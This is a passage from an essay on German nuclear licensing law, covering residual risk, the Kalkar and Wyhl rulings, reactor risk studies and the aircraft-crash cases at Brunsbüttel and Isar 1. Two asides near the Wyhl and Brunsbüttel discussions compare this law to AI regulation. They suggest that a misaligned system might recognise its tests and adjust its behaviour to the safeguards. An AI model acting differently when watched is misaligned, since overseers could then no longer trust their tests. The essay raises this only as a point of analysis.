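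In 1978 the Court found no reason to order a review, since the government did not expect to decide on commercial breeders before the 1990s. The Kalkar reactor would hold about 900 kilograms of plutonium and send about a third of its fuel for reprocessing each year. According to the Court, two large conventional reactors discharged about as much plutonium in their spent fuel each year. Kalkar alone would therefore not create the plutonium economy that Maas and the Münster judges feared.

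It is less certain that the duty works well in practice. The political organs have the first say on whether the signs of danger are strong enough, but they may be reluctant to admit that they made a mistake, and the money involved adds to this reluctance. The company building the reactor, which had an interest in finishing it, told the Court that investors had already put in about 1.2 billion marks. By its figures, Germany would have to pay another 1.11 billion marks to finish the reactor, but up to 2 billion to abandon it. According to Lawrence, the chance of changing a long-term plan generally shrinks in proportion to the money already spent on it. Parliament may therefore gain new knowledge only when it can no longer easily afford to act on it.

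### Whether practical reason is a measure at all

The most obvious objection to the threshold is that nobody can measure it. The Freiburg and Würzburg courts had disagreed about burst protection, and each could have cited practical reason to support its ruling. An authority that approves a plant can always declare the remaining risk practically excluded, and a neighbour has no numerical limit to prove it wrong.

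A numerical limit would not easily solve this problem, because the calculated probability of a rare accident depends on models, and the authority would still have to decide which model to trust. Lawrence, who was critical of the measure of practical reason, also considered it impossible to fix the residual risk by statute. The objection is right that the threshold does not make the results of close cases predictable. Its main effect is to make the authority justify its confidence scientifically. A neighbour can still challenge that justification, for instance by showing that the authority overlooked an experiment or relied on an untested assumption.

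The lack of a numerical threshold matters more when there are many plants. Nuclear power supplied about 9 per cent of West Germany's electricity in 1975 and 36 per cent at the end of 1985, when 19 plants were running. Lawrence reports the criticism that authorities and courts examined each plant separately and so failed to control the growth of the total risk. Suppose an authority considers a severe accident practically excluded when its probability is 1 in a million per plant per year (an invented figure). For 19 similar plants over 40 years, the probability of at least one such accident is about 1 in 1,300. Each licence may have been correct, but no authority ever decided that citizens should bear the total risk.

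The Court would presumably reply that the number of reactors is a matter for parliament, which can limit it or end their use. That is consistent with the rest of the decision, but it leaves a gap in individual protection, because a person living among several plants bears their combined risk while each licensing procedure deals with only one.

### Whether the limit of knowledge hides a political choice

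Lawrence also objected to the phrase "socially adequate". He argued that it states the result of a prior value judgement and does not explain how residual risk fits into the system of basic rights. German constitutional law allows the state to restrict a right only on recognised grounds. If residual risk restricts the right to physical integrity, calling the burden adequate does not supply such a ground. Nor does it explain, if residual risk lies outside that right, why the right ends where an accident becomes sufficiently improbable.

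The dispute about the concrete mantle illustrates the weakness. Engineers knew how a vessel might burst and how a mantle might limit the damage. A state that licenses the reactor without a mantle exposes people living nearby to a risk that it understands and could reduce, and it does so partly because the mantle costs money. The limits of human knowledge do not seem enough to justify this, though they explain much better why citizens must live with failures that nobody has thought of.

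A defender of the decision can answer that knowledge matters at an earlier stage, when the authority asks whether science considers the mantle necessary. If the evidence practically excludes a burst, the remaining doubt is whether that evidence is wrong, and this doubt does come from the limits of knowledge. The answer works for the finding that a burst is practically excluded, but it does not show that the doubt is inescapable. A mantle would protect people even if the evidence were wrong, and a country without reactors would not have the doubt at all.

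The Court had itself said that only parliament may decide to use nuclear energy. The residual risk of reactors is therefore unavoidable only for a society that has decided to use them. The Court could more accurately have said that parliament imposes this burden and science keeps it small. The legal result might have been the same, but the Court would have had to explain why the benefits of nuclear power justify the burden.

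### Consent and the claim to zero risk

The people who bear the burden did not agree to it individually. The sociologist Ulrich Beck made a broader version of this complaint in *Risk Society* (1986), whose German edition opens with a discussion of the Chernobyl disaster. As Kersten summarises him, industrial countries built up a kind of "risk contract" through their laws, under which people may create risks for others if they take technical precautions and compensation or insurance covers the damage. A country becomes a risk society when its risks exceed these terms, because an accident could cause damage that nobody can control or compensate for. If Beck is right, citizens cannot have consented to reactors even tacitly, because the contract does not cover such risks.

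The Atomic Energy Act provides for both terms. Section 7(2) no. 3 requires precaution, and no. 4 requires the applicant to make financial provision for its statutory liability. But money is a poor remedy for thousands of cancers or land left uninhabitable for decades. Kersten adds that risk societies tend to exclude residual risk from political debate. The Court's wording may have contributed to this, because voters have little reason to argue about something that judges describe as inescapable.

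The main reply is that nobody in a free society can claim a life without risks from others. Kersten points out that the freedoms of research, occupation and property protect the activities that advance technology, and that these activities create risks nobody can fully predict. A right to zero risk would give every citizen a veto over what everyone else may do. Parliament decides on behalf of people who disagree, as it does on taxes and roads, and its duty to protect them limits the risks it may impose on them.

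This reply refutes the view that nobody may ever take a calculated risk with other people's lives. It is less effective against Maas, who also asked parliament to say how much risk it was imposing and to prefer a safer source of electricity. Granting both demands would not give anyone a right to zero risk. The Court refused them for institutional reasons. It thought fixed limits would soon be out of date, and it left the choice of energy sources to politicians whom voters can replace.

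Voters cannot replace politicians who made their decisions centuries earlier. The Münster judges had noted that plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,390 years, so each generation would have to pass on its knowledge of the stored waste to the next. The Constitutional Court had no objection to parliament's view that the waste did not yet require new legislation. The court described residual risk as a burden on all citizens. This justification is weaker for later generations than for citizens who use the electricity and can vote, because later generations will inherit the waste without having had the electricity or a vote.

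## 1979 to 1991: who decides what the science requires

Under the Kalkar decision, an authority may license a reactor only if harm is practically excluded according to current science, but scientists disagreed about pressure vessels, earthquakes and small doses of radiation. Letting judges settle these disputes would leave people trained in law to decide how strong a steel vessel has to be, but neighbours would have to trust the licensing ministry if it settled them and nobody could check its work. In several cases between 1979 and 1985, German courts left the decision to the ministry and set conditions for how it must decide.

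### Mülheim-Kärlich and protection through procedure

The licensing authority granted a first partial licence for a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine near Koblenz. The builders then changed their plans, and the authority approved the changes without involving the public again. This departed from the usual procedure, in which, according to Danzmann, the authority had to announce a complete application in its official gazette and in a daily newspaper read near the site. A woman who lived near Mülheim-Kärlich took the matter as far as the Federal Constitutional Court.

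Until December 1979, the administrative courts regarded participation as a way for the authority to inform itself, according to Wolf's *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht*, a 1984 essay on the Constitutional Court's environmental cases. On that view, a neighbour whom the authority forgot to hear has lost nothing if the licence turns out to be right. That month, the Constitutional Court rejected this view for nuclear licensing. It held that the state had created the rules on participation to fulfil its duty to protect life and health, so an authority that disregards them may violate the neighbour's basic rights.

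The woman still lost. She had challenged a ruling in summary proceedings, in which a court weighs both sides' interests to decide whether construction may continue until the main judgment, and the majority let that ruling stand. Two judges, Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner, dissented. Wolf found it hard to understand how the Court could proclaim procedural rights and then give them so little weight.

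Their dissent starts from the open wording of section 7, which leaves neighbours unable to find out from the Act what protection they are owed. Simon and Heußner accepted the Kalkar decision's defence of open wording, but asked in return for a formal procedure, reviewable by the courts, to ensure that somebody examines the decisive points. They thought such a procedure made open terms easier to accept, and that how the authority conducts it and who can influence the result therefore matter constitutionally.

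Wolf doubted that hearings could deliver it. The dissenters conceded that participation works only if everyone behaves fairly and reasonably, and Wolf pointed out that applicants and authorities often reach an informal understanding before any objector sees the file. The more effort a formal procedure takes, the more they gain by avoiding it. He counted public hearings among examples of failed communication. But his observation also supports judicial review of the procedure, because a neighbour who cannot force the authority to disclose a calculation has no chance of finding a mistake in it.

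### Sasbach and what judges may review

The Kalkar decision had left open how closely judges may examine a technical assessment and referred to a judgment of the same year about a power station at Voerde, in which the Federal Administrative Court had presumed official technical rules to be correct. The presumption spared judges much work, but it was unclear whether it suited reactors, where an authority may not simply follow the prevailing opinion.

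Sasbach, a municipality next to Wyhl, owned land near the planned reactor and objected to the plant, but the administrative courts refused to consider objections that it had not raised properly in time. In July 1982 the Constitutional Court dismissed its complaint. The court held that a municipality, as part of the state, could not rely on the basic right to property, and that the law could require objectors to present their case during the licensing procedure or lose it. Neighbours with a right to be heard therefore had to explain their concerns early, sometimes before they had found an expert to help them.

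The Court added a remark about judicial review that became more important than the dispute. When an authority has investigated without arbitrariness and reached an assessment, the administrative courts must review whether that assessment is lawful, but they may not replace it with their own. Ministries have since relied on the prohibition on replacing the assessment, and objectors on the duty to review it. The two rules are compatible, but they leave open what makes an assessment of scientific evidence unlawful.

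### Wyhl: suspicion is enough to require precaution

The Federal Administrative Court answered this question in its Wyhl judgment of 19 December 1985, which ended the litigation over the first partial licence for the plant on the Upper Rhine. *Licensing procedure by steps, indemnity precaution, control by administrative courts* (1986) identifies three problems in the judgment: licensing in stages, the meaning of precaution and the intensity of judicial review. It describes all three as significant well beyond nuclear law.

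On precaution, the judges interpreted section 7(2) no. 3 by the Act's purpose of protecting life and health, rather than starting from the police-law concept of danger. They concluded that an applicant's duties begin before anybody can establish a danger. When scientists can neither confirm nor deny that one event would cause another, the harm is only suspected, and the judges spoke of a "potential for concern" (Besorgnispotential). The authority must take such harm into account even if missing knowledge is the only reason it cannot be excluded.

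They also widened the evidence an authority must consider. It may not judge the probability of harm from engineering experience alone. It must also consider protective measures based on "merely theoretical" reflections and calculations, if it needs them to exclude risks reliably despite gaps in knowledge. Critics of the concrete mantle had argued that a theoretical chain of events is no danger if it has never occurred. Even if they were right about danger, the authority would still have to take that chain of events into account.

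In the Kalkar example of the invented weld, Marburger would probably have let the authority ignore a single laboratory's report of growing cracks if nobody had repeated the experiment. After Wyhl, the authority must either explain why the cracks are not a reason for concern or require a measure against them, such as a lower operating pressure until other laboratories have checked the result.

The judgment also weakens the distinction Nolte discussed between averting danger and taking precautions against mere risk, under which technical feasibility limits the precautions required. If suspected harm falls under the same requirement as established danger, an applicant cannot easily argue that he need only guard against it with what engineers can already build.

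Still, the judges upheld the licence without the mantle. The authority must consider theoretical failures, but it need not guard against every failure that somebody can imagine. Once it has examined the theory and found good scientific grounds for dismissing it, the remaining doubt is residual risk.

### Wyhl: the authority weighs the science

The Wyhl judgment left it to the executive to judge whether those grounds are good enough. The executive assesses scientific disputes and the resulting risks, and an administrative court may not substitute its own assessment. The Higher Administrative Court of Hesse summarised the rule this way in a letter of February 2008, which Rülle-Hengesbach (2008) quotes in a brief for residents who wanted to shut down the Biblis B reactor. Lawyers call this rule the executive assessment prerogative.

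The reasons come largely from the Kalkar decision. A ministry can commission studies, consult several disciplines and change its requirements when research changes, whereas a court hears one case with the evidence the parties bring. Ministers also answer to parliament for the risks they accept.

When it uses this prerogative, the authority must investigate the risks thoroughly, consider all scientifically defensible opinions, including minority opinions, and allow for uncertainty by making cautious assumptions. Judges check whether it has done this. If the file on the weld does not mention the laboratory's report, they can annul the licence. If the officials discussed the report, consulted other metallurgists and gave a tenable reason for rejecting it, the licence stands, even if the judges find the laboratory more convincing.

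As a result, two authorities can read the same reports and lawfully reach opposite conclusions. One might find the weld safe and the other unsafe, and a court could uphold both decisions. In a disputed case, the "state of science and technology" includes a judgement by whoever has to weigh the opinions, so an expert cannot simply look it up.

Rülle-Hengesbach, arguing for the residents, objected that this restraint is hard to reconcile with Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees access to the courts against acts of public authority. She also argued that it did not apply to her case. In her account, the Hessian ministry had adopted all of its expert's conclusions and expressly declined to investigate for itself, so there was no executive assessment that a court had to respect. This argument seems sound whatever the facts at Biblis were, because the prerogative protects the weighing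 of evidence, and an authority that has not weighed any cannot rely on it.

The Mülheim-Kärlich case suggests that the remaining review is more than a formality. The Higher Administrative Court of Rhineland-Palatinate examined how the authority had assessed the earthquake risk there and annulled the first partial licence on 21 November 1995. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the annulment on 14 January 1998, in a judgment that expressly recognised the prerogative. But by then the company had already built the plant and put it into operation, and it threatened to claim compensation from the federal state (Land) whose authority had issued the licence. Most other suits against German reactors failed, and higher courts usually overturned lower-court rulings that annulled a licence.

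### The experts behind the authority

Wolf raised a different objection a year before the Wyhl judgment. The Constitutional Court had pictured an executive that keeps up with science, but the licensing authorities had too few scientists of their own and relied on outside experts, some from the reactor industry and the electricity companies. The rules that officials applied came from similar sources. Of about 400 sets of rules on nuclear technology, only about a dozen were actual legal provisions. The rest included 51 decisions by a committee of the Länder, more than 100 standards from the standards institute DIN, over 100 planned rules of the Kerntechnischer Ausschuss, and recommendations from advisory commissions.

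According to Wolf, the legal provisions mainly governed procedure, while the other rules set the risks that a plant may pose. Guidelines of the Reactor Safety Commission, an advisory body, defined even the "greatest assumed accident" (größter anzunehmender Unfall, or GAU), the worst accident that a plant's safety systems must control. Wolf suspected that "practical reason" might amount to the standard of the practitioners who assess risks for a living, in which case the highest tier would in practice resemble the lowest.

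The Wyhl judgment only partly answers this objection. An authority that must consider minority opinions cannot defend a licence merely by citing a rulebook, and a neighbour can point to research that the rulebook omits. But the judgment also gave some official guidelines more weight. It held that courts must in principle accept the ministry's general method for calculating radiation doses, because the method makes the legal standard concrete, as long as new knowledge has not overtaken it. This makes decisions more uniform, but it also means that whoever drafts the method settles many later cases in advance.

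Wolf's figures show how much of the detail came from outside parliament, but not that any particular rule was too lax. Engineers who work with reactors may write strict rules because they know how reactors fail. A neighbour challenging a rule would have to show where it departs from the evidence, and few can afford the experts needed to do that.

### How conservative assumptions cover gaps in knowledge

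In the Wyhl judgment, the court told authorities to make sufficiently conservative assumptions, meaning ones that err on the side of caution, when the evidence is incomplete. These assumptions make the plant's calculated performance worse, and the applicant still has to show that the plant is safe enough.

Radiation doses are a convenient example because the law does give figures for them. In the 1980s the Radiation Protection Ordinance allowed a plant in normal operation to expose a member of the public to at most 30 millirem a year through the air or through water. To check compliance, the authority has to estimate how much radioactive material escapes, how much of it grass takes up, how much passes into milk and how much milk a person drinks. The calculation assumes a person at the least favourable spot who eats food produced there. Hardly anyone lives like that, so real doses should be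 lower.

Suppose experiments on the uptake by grass give widely scattered results. The calculated dose is 5 millirem with a middle value for the uptake and 25 with the highest credible value (all these doses are invented). The authority can license the plant without knowing which value is correct, because even 25 is below the limit. If the highest credible value gives 45 millirem, which is above the limit, the applicant has to reduce the emissions or pay for measurements that narrow the range. Either option costs the applicant money, so the applicant has a reason to support research that would remove the uncertainty.

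One limit of the method is that an assumption can be cautious for one hazard but not for another. An engineer who assumes that the emergency pumps deliver very little water is being cautious about whether the core stays cool. But a large flow of cold water can crack a hot vessel wall, so for that hazard the cautious assumption is that the pumps deliver a lot. The engineer has to know about both hazards to choose correctly. The method also can't cover a failure that nobody has thought of, because there is no value to set high or low.

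If a court ever applied the Wyhl judgment to AI, an AI developer would in this respect be in a harder position than a reactor operator (an inference, like the earlier ones). Scientists who disagree about how much caesium grass takes up still agree on what they are measuring, so an authority can use the highest credible value. Alignment has no comparable quantity, but the authority could instead assume that the system is misaligned, and the developer would then have to show that other safeguards prevent serious harm.

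### The reactor risk studies of 1979 and 1989

Engineers had estimated technical risks since the days of the steam engine, but modern risk analysis developed in the early 1960s from statistics, insurance mathematics and studies of equipment failure. In 1979 the German reactor safety society, GRS, published the first phase of a risk study commissioned by the Federal Ministry of Research. Both this phase and the second, published in 1989, used the Biblis B plant as their model.

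This type of reactor had never had a core melt, so the analysts broke the accident down into events that they could count or estimate. They began with a disturbance such as a leaking pipe and followed what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. If small leaks occur once in 100 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, for example, this route to a core melt has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. The analysts added up the probabilities of all the routes they had found to get the total.

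The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a plant has four emergency pumps, any one of which would be enough, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million attempts. But a technician may have filled all four with the wrong oil. If such a shared fault occurs once in 10,000 attempts, it is 10,000 times more likely than four independent failures, and the reliability of each pump hardly matters. Analysts try to include shared faults and human errors, but they have much less data on them.

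The 1979 study estimated the frequency of a core melt at about 1 in 10,000 a year. The 1989 study estimated the frequency of accidents that the safety systems fail to control at about 3 in 100,000 a year. With emergency measures by the operating crew included, such as opening valves to lower the pressure so that other pumps can supply water, its estimate for a core melt was about 4 in a million a year. The table applies these figures to 19 plants running for 40 years, assuming for simplicity that all of them resemble Biblis B.

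| Study | Event | Frequency per plant and year | Chance of at least one in 19 plants over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Core melt | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 14 |
| 1989 | Safety systems fail to control the accident | 3 in 100,000 | About 1 in 44 |
| 1989 | Core melt despite measures by the crew | 4 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 330 |

A chance of 1 in 14 is hard to describe as practically excluded. But a core melt does not necessarily lead to a disaster, because the containment building may hold back most of the radioactive material. Licensing was also based on a defined list of accidents, up to the GAU, rather than on these figures. The applicant had to show that the plant would control the accidents on the list. Core melts lay beyond it, and authorities in effect treated them as residual risk. The studies gave a rough estimate of that risk.

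Some engineers and lawyers hoped that a number could now mark the threshold. It would apply to every plant, and a neighbour could see whether the applicant had met it. The two studies show why this is difficult. If the limit had been a core-melt frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, Biblis B would have exceeded it by a factor of 10 in 1979. In 1989 the plant would have met it only if the authority counted the crew's emergency measures. The plant and its procedures had improved, but the result also depended on what the analysts chose to include. An authority would first have to decide what to count, and under the Wyhl judgment that decision would be part of its assessment of the science.

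The studies were more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating the total risk. The 1979 analysis showed that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a main coolant pipe, the accident designers had concentrated on. Engineers could use this result even if the total was wrong by a factor of 10.

Wolf worried that numbers would prevail anyway. Lawyers had produced many terms for degrees of risk, such as "danger", "suspected danger" and "residual risk", but officials could not tell from them where to draw the line. An official who has to choose between such terms and a precise-looking figure will probably use the figure. This gives courts a reason to insist, as the Wyhl judgment does, on an explanation of how uncertain the figure is and what it leaves out.

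### How the Kalkar reactor ended

Construction continued at Kalkar. The Constitutional Court had told the state to watch for signs that the feared dangers were becoming real, and in 1979 the Bundestag set up a commission of inquiry on future nuclear energy policy, with members of parliament and outside experts. The commission compared ways of supplying the country with energy, with and without breeders, and asked for a closer study of the Kalkar reactor's risks.

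Two teams carried out the study. GRS concluded that the breeder posed no greater risk than a reactor like Biblis B. A group of scientists critical of the project replied that the calculations could not support such a comparison, particularly for an accident in which the core of a breeder becomes more reactive as it melts. The commission thus had two contradictory expert opinions. According to the Kalkar decision, an authority has to take a position in that situation. In 1982 a majority of the commission recommended that the reactor should operate, and in December the Bundestag withdrew its reservation against putting it into service.

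The builders finished the plant in the mid-1980s, and it needed only the last licences for loading fuel and starting operation. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia had to grant these, because the Länder administer the Atomic Energy Act on behalf of the Federation. According to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, the project had met all licensing requirements until the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Afterwards the Land wanted experts to re-examine whether the breeder's safety concept was sound. The same government strongly supported a uranium enrichment project with Britain and the Netherlands, so it was not opposed to nuclear technology in general.

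The federal environment minister considered the matter settled and in 1988 instructed the Land to proceed on that basis. The Land challenged the instruction in the Constitutional Court, using the special procedure for disputes between the Federation and a Land, and lost on 22 May 1990 in the decision known as Kalkar II. Gille (2002), in *The Kernkraftwerk Biblis-A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court*, describes this procedure in connection with a later case.

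The Court held that the Land acts towards applicants and neighbours in its own name, but that the Federation may take over the decision on the substance at any time. A Land can therefore complain that an instruction is unclear or that the minister did not consult it first, but not that the instruction is wrong or even unlawful in substance. The Court made an exception for extreme cases in which nobody could responsibly carry out the instruction because of a general danger to life or other important interests. So if a federal minister and a Land disagree about what science requires, the minister normally prevails, and the Land must defend in its own name an assessment it may consider mistaken.

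After the minister won, the reactor still could not start because it lacked some licences. The instruction covered only the basis on which the Land had to continue the procedure, which could still take years. Keeping the finished plant ready was expensive, and the reactor had by then cost about 7 billion marks, roughly three times the total cost the company had stated to the Court in 1978.

The reasons for building the breeder had also weakened. West Germany had wanted breeders because it had little uranium and feared shortages. The political journal APuZ (1986) reported a world fuel surplus, with OPEC's oil production down from about 1.5 billion tonnes in 1973 to 0.8 billion in 1985, and expected no unusual supply risks for nuclear fuel in the coming years either. Breeders also make economic sense only if plutonium is recovered from spent fuel, and in 1989 the electricity companies gave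 up the reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria that would have done this.

In March 1991 the federal research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, announced the end of the project. The government blamed the Land for delaying the licence, and neither the electricity companies nor the manufacturer wanted to go on paying for a plant that might never run. No court had found a necessary precaution missing, and no authority had refused the licence on that ground. The legal standard contributed indirectly, because it entitled the Land to ask after Chernobyl whether the old assessment was still correct, and each year of delay added to the project's cost.

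## 2001 to 2023: attacks, Fukushima and the moving boundary of residual risk

German licensing authorities used to consider an aircraft crash on a nuclear plant too improbable to require precaution under section 7(2) no. 3. If they wanted thicker walls anyway, they relied on their discretion to refuse a licence. The attacks of 11 September 2001 weakened this reasoning, because accident statistics do not show how likely someone is to fly an airliner into a reactor deliberately.

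In July 2002 the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK 2002) adopted an opinion on the deliberate crash of a large aircraft into one of the halls where operators store casks of spent fuel until Germany has a final repository. It assumed the crash would happen and assessed only the consequences. In March 2003 the Federal Interior Ministry judged that a deliberate crash was improbable but could not be ruled out. That left the courts to decide whether such a crash is a residual risk.

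### Brunsbüttel: an attack becomes a matter of precaution

On 28 November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a storage hall beside the Brunsbüttel reactor in Schleswig-Holstein. The operator could keep up to 80 casks there for 40 years, behind concrete walls 1.2 metres thick. A man who lived about 6 kilometres away sued because he feared that terrorists might crash an airliner into the hall or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks.

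Section 6 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs such storage, requires the same precaution as section 7. Section 6(2) no. 4 also requires protection against interference by third parties. In January 2007 the Higher Administrative Court in Schleswig accepted that this includes terrorism, but dismissed the suit. It reasoned that terrorists aim at the state and the public, so the operator owes this protection to the public and individual neighbours cannot demand it.

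The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008) set that ruling aside on 10 April 2008. It held that experts can define the area over which an attack would spread radiation, and that people who live there can invoke the Act whatever the attackers' aim. A neighbour does not lose the claim because thousands of others face the same danger, since their number does not change the risk to each person. The Kalkar decision had left open whether the individual's risk counts, and the 2008 ruling settles that it does, at least in a neighbour's lawsuit.

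The operator also argued that the attack belonged to residual risk, relying on a system of four safety levels. Levels 1 and 2 prevent accidents during normal operation and disturbances. At level 3, safety systems control a defined list of accidents that the plant was designed to handle. Level 4 covers events beyond that list, such as an aircraft crash. In 1997 another senate of the Federal Administrative Court had placed accidents beyond the list in residual risk. This helped operators, because neighbours cannot sue to have residual risk reduced.

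The Federal Administrative Court rejected that view in 2008. Since the Wyhl judgment, authorities have had to take account of harm that scientists merely suspect, so the court reasoned that it made no sense to leave clearly recognised accident scenarios to their discretion. Practice at the time already required measures on level 4, and any measure that the state of science and technology requires is part of the necessary precaution, so an event that requires such a measure no longer counts as residual risk.

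The same judgment describes residual risk as a remainder that nobody can reduce any further. Taken literally, this would exclude most of what counts as residual risk. At Wyhl, for example, a concrete mantle could have reduced the risk of a burst vessel, yet the courts did not require one. The judges in the later case can hardly have meant to reverse that result, since they also confirmed that a neighbour has no claim to further reductions once harm is practically excluded. It is more consistent to follow the Kalkar decision and read residual risk as the risk that remains after the necessary precautions, even if more spending could reduce it further.

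The judges also explained that the usual design values do not suit an attack, because they assume a largely fixed course of events, whereas a terrorist acts with a purpose and is hard to predict. Protection therefore depends on the operator and the security forces acting together. This distinction might matter for AI, although no court is known to have applied it there. A misaligned system that recognises its tests resembles an attacker more than a failing pump, because its behaviour may depend on the safeguards it faces.

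The neighbour had not yet won, because the case went back to the Schleswig court. Under the executive assessment prerogative, the licensing authority decides how much protection is necessary, and the Schleswig court had never examined how the Federal Office had made that decision.

### The aircraft that the authority left out

On 19 June the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013) annulled the licence. The Federal Office had written in the licence that a deliberate crash was not residual risk. The operator now said that the office had examined the crash voluntarily, because the public would hardly have accepted new nuclear buildings so soon after the attacks in New York. The judges held the office to that classification, and they were bound by the 2008 judgment in any case.

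For the licence, the inspection company TÜV had calculated what would happen if an aircraft hit the hall. To estimate the speeds and angles of impact, the experts had questioned pilots and used a flight simulator. TÜV concluded that the building would remain standing, but that some impacts could tear openings of up to about 150 square metres and let in a limited amount of kerosene. It expected the kerosene to burn for 17 minutes at up to 1,100 degrees Celsius, and the radiation released to stay below the level at which the authorities evacuate people.

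The judges objected to the choice of aircraft but found no fault with the speeds, the angles or the model of the building. The office had not examined the Airbus A380, which was not yet in service in 2003. But Lufthansa had ordered fifteen in 2001, and Airbus would deliver some of them from Hamburg, not far from the site. The licence was to last 40 years. In 2012 the Federal Administrative Court had decided, in a case about storage at the Unterweser plant, that an authority must consider any means of attack that it can foresee becoming available during the licence period.

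The office replied that it had lacked construction data. The neighbour produced magazine articles from 2003 that gave the aircraft's weight and the position and capacity of its tanks. The office's experts had not contacted Airbus until 2005. The court considered a rough estimate possible and necessary. It added that an authority responsible for assessing a risk must ask the manufacturer for any further information it needs.

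The office also argued that a larger aircraft would make no difference because smaller ones had produced radiation doses so far below the limit. This argument is reasonable if the dose rises steadily with the size of the aircraft, but the dose may jump instead. A wall can withstand impacts up to a certain force and collapse above it, so a slightly heavier aircraft might do far more damage. Engineers call this a "cliff edge". The A380 was about 60 per cent heavier than the Airbus A340 and could hold about 50 per cent more kerosene.

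In 2010 the office had its experts examine the A380 after all. They calculated a dose of 0.0014 millisieverts at the nearest homes, about 1/70,000 of the evacuation level of 100 millisieverts. The judges doubted the method because the experts had applied results for the A340 to the A380, and results for two selected storage halls to all the others. The judges also could not read the study, because the office kept it secret. They did not decide whether the study made up for the earlier omission, since another mistake was enough to annul the licence.

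The second mistake was in the amount of kerosene assumed to enter the hall, which one crash in five would exceed. An expert explained that specialists had discussed this value and chosen it to avoid exaggerating the total, since other assumptions were already cautious. His argument had some merit. If five independent inputs each have a one-in-five chance of being worse than assumed, all five will be worse in only 1 case in 3,125. But the amount of kerosene largely determines the fire, and the judges saw no scientific reason to leave out the worst fifth of cases. The other assumptions might have compensated for this, but the office would have had to show that they did.

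The judgment does not establish that the hall was dangerous, and the neighbour did not have to prove that a better investigation would have led the office to refuse the licence. To predict the office's decision, judges would have to assess the risk themselves, which the prerogative forbids. Where secrecy or missing evidence prevents proof of a decisive fact, the authority bears the consequences. The prerogative usually helps the authority, but here the judges had to annul the licence because the prerogative barred them from correcting the calculation it depended on.

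In January 2015 the Federal Administrative Court let the annulment stand, which made it final. Strahlentelex's *Das Aus für die Zwischenlager ist auch das Aus für die AKW* ("The end for the storage halls is also the end for the nuclear power plants", 2015), an article in an anti-nuclear newsletter, argued that Green ministers in the Länder could now shut down the remaining reactors. The ministers did not do so, and the ruling concerned only Brunsbüttel.

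### The same attack on a less attractive target

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Judgment of 21 January 2021* (2021) concerned Isar 1, a Bavarian reactor that had stopped producing electricity in 2011. The authority licensed the first phase of its dismantling in 2017, and an environmental association sued. Among other things, the association wanted new areas for temporarily storing low- and medium-level radioactive material from the dismantling to be protected against a deliberate airliner crash.

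This time the judges allowed the authority to count the attack as residual risk. The new areas contained comparatively little that could cause harm and had little symbolic value. The judges thought it inconceivable that terrorists would choose them over the much larger reactor building visible next to them, which still held spent fuel when the authority granted the licence. The site also had a hall full of casks and a second reactor, Isar 2, that was still running.

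The lower court had gone further and treated a crash on the whole decommissioned plant as residual risk, because nuclear fission had stopped and nobody needed the plant for electricity any more. The Federal Administrative Court rejected this, reasoning that decommissioning made the reactor building a less attractive target but did not put an attack beyond all likelihood, especially while the building contained spent fuel. The lower court's mistake did not change the outcome, since the old operating licence still covered the building.

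| Target of the crash | Radioactive contents | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage hall at Brunsbüttel | Spent fuel in casks | Precaution | Officials could not rule out the attack |
| Reactor building of Isar 1 | Spent fuel in a pool | Precaution | Attack less likely after the shutdown, but still conceivable |
| New storage areas at Isar 1 | Low- and medium-level material | May be residual risk | Little potential for harm, and better targets nearby |

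An attack on the same site in the same year with the same aircraft can thus fall on either side of the boundary. This fits the inverse rule from police law, since an attack on the new areas could do far less harm. The argument about better targets is less secure, because it works only while those targets exist, and operators are removing them. Once the fuel and the large buildings are gone, the authority will have to rely mainly on how little harm an attack could do.

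The ruling also shows a limit to dynamic protection. The association argued that reactors of Isar 1's type no longer met modern safety standards. The judges replied that this might be true, but the application was for dismantling the plant, not for building and running it. When the authority reviews a new application, it has to examine only what the new measures change. It can therefore apply new knowledge to an old licence only by using a separate power, such as the one in section 17.

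### The clause on further precaution

In 2010 the federal government decided to let the existing reactors run longer. The Eleventh Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act allowed them to produce more electricity than the limits agreed in 2002 between the previous government and the electricity companies. The Twelfth Amendment, of 8 December 2010, added section 7d, which obliges licence holders to contribute to "further precaution" against risks to the general public.

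Neighbours had reason to worry about the wording of section 7d, even though it called for more precaution. A 1994 clause had used almost the same words for accidents beyond the design of new reactors. In 1997 the Federal Administrative Court had inferred from those words that such measures merely reduced residual risk and that neighbours could not sue for them. Courts could have read section 7d the same way and so undone the 2008 judgment. The Unterweser judgment of 2012 held that, for attacks by third parties, section 7d leaves a neighbour's claim to the necessary protection unchanged, and the Schleswig court followed it.

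The clause is still hard to reconcile with the description of residual risk as risk that nobody can reduce further. If the necessary precaution already covers all reducible risk, section 7d has nothing left to regulate. The section makes sense only if operators can further reduce the risk from a plant that is already safe enough.

### Fukushima and the Thirteenth Amendment

In March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami caused the reactor disaster at Fukushima in Japan. The German government asked two groups of experts for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission examined how well German plants could withstand floods, earthquakes, aircraft crashes and other causes of accidents, and reported in May that the plants were highly robust. An Ethics Commission on energy supply reported the same month. Kersten summarises its findings as follows: the risks of nuclear energy had not changed, but people perceived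 them differently because they no longer saw a large accident as merely hypothetical.

The Ethics Commission gave three reasons for a new assessment. First, the accident had happened in a technologically advanced country, so Germans could no longer assume that such an accident was impossible in Germany. Second, weeks later, nobody could say when the disaster would end or how far the damage would reach. Third, the natural events had exceeded what the reactors were designed to withstand. The third reason concerns more than perception, because if experts in Japan had underestimated the height of a tsunami, experts elsewhere might have made comparable mistakes, which is a reason to trust their estimates less even where no tsunami can occur.

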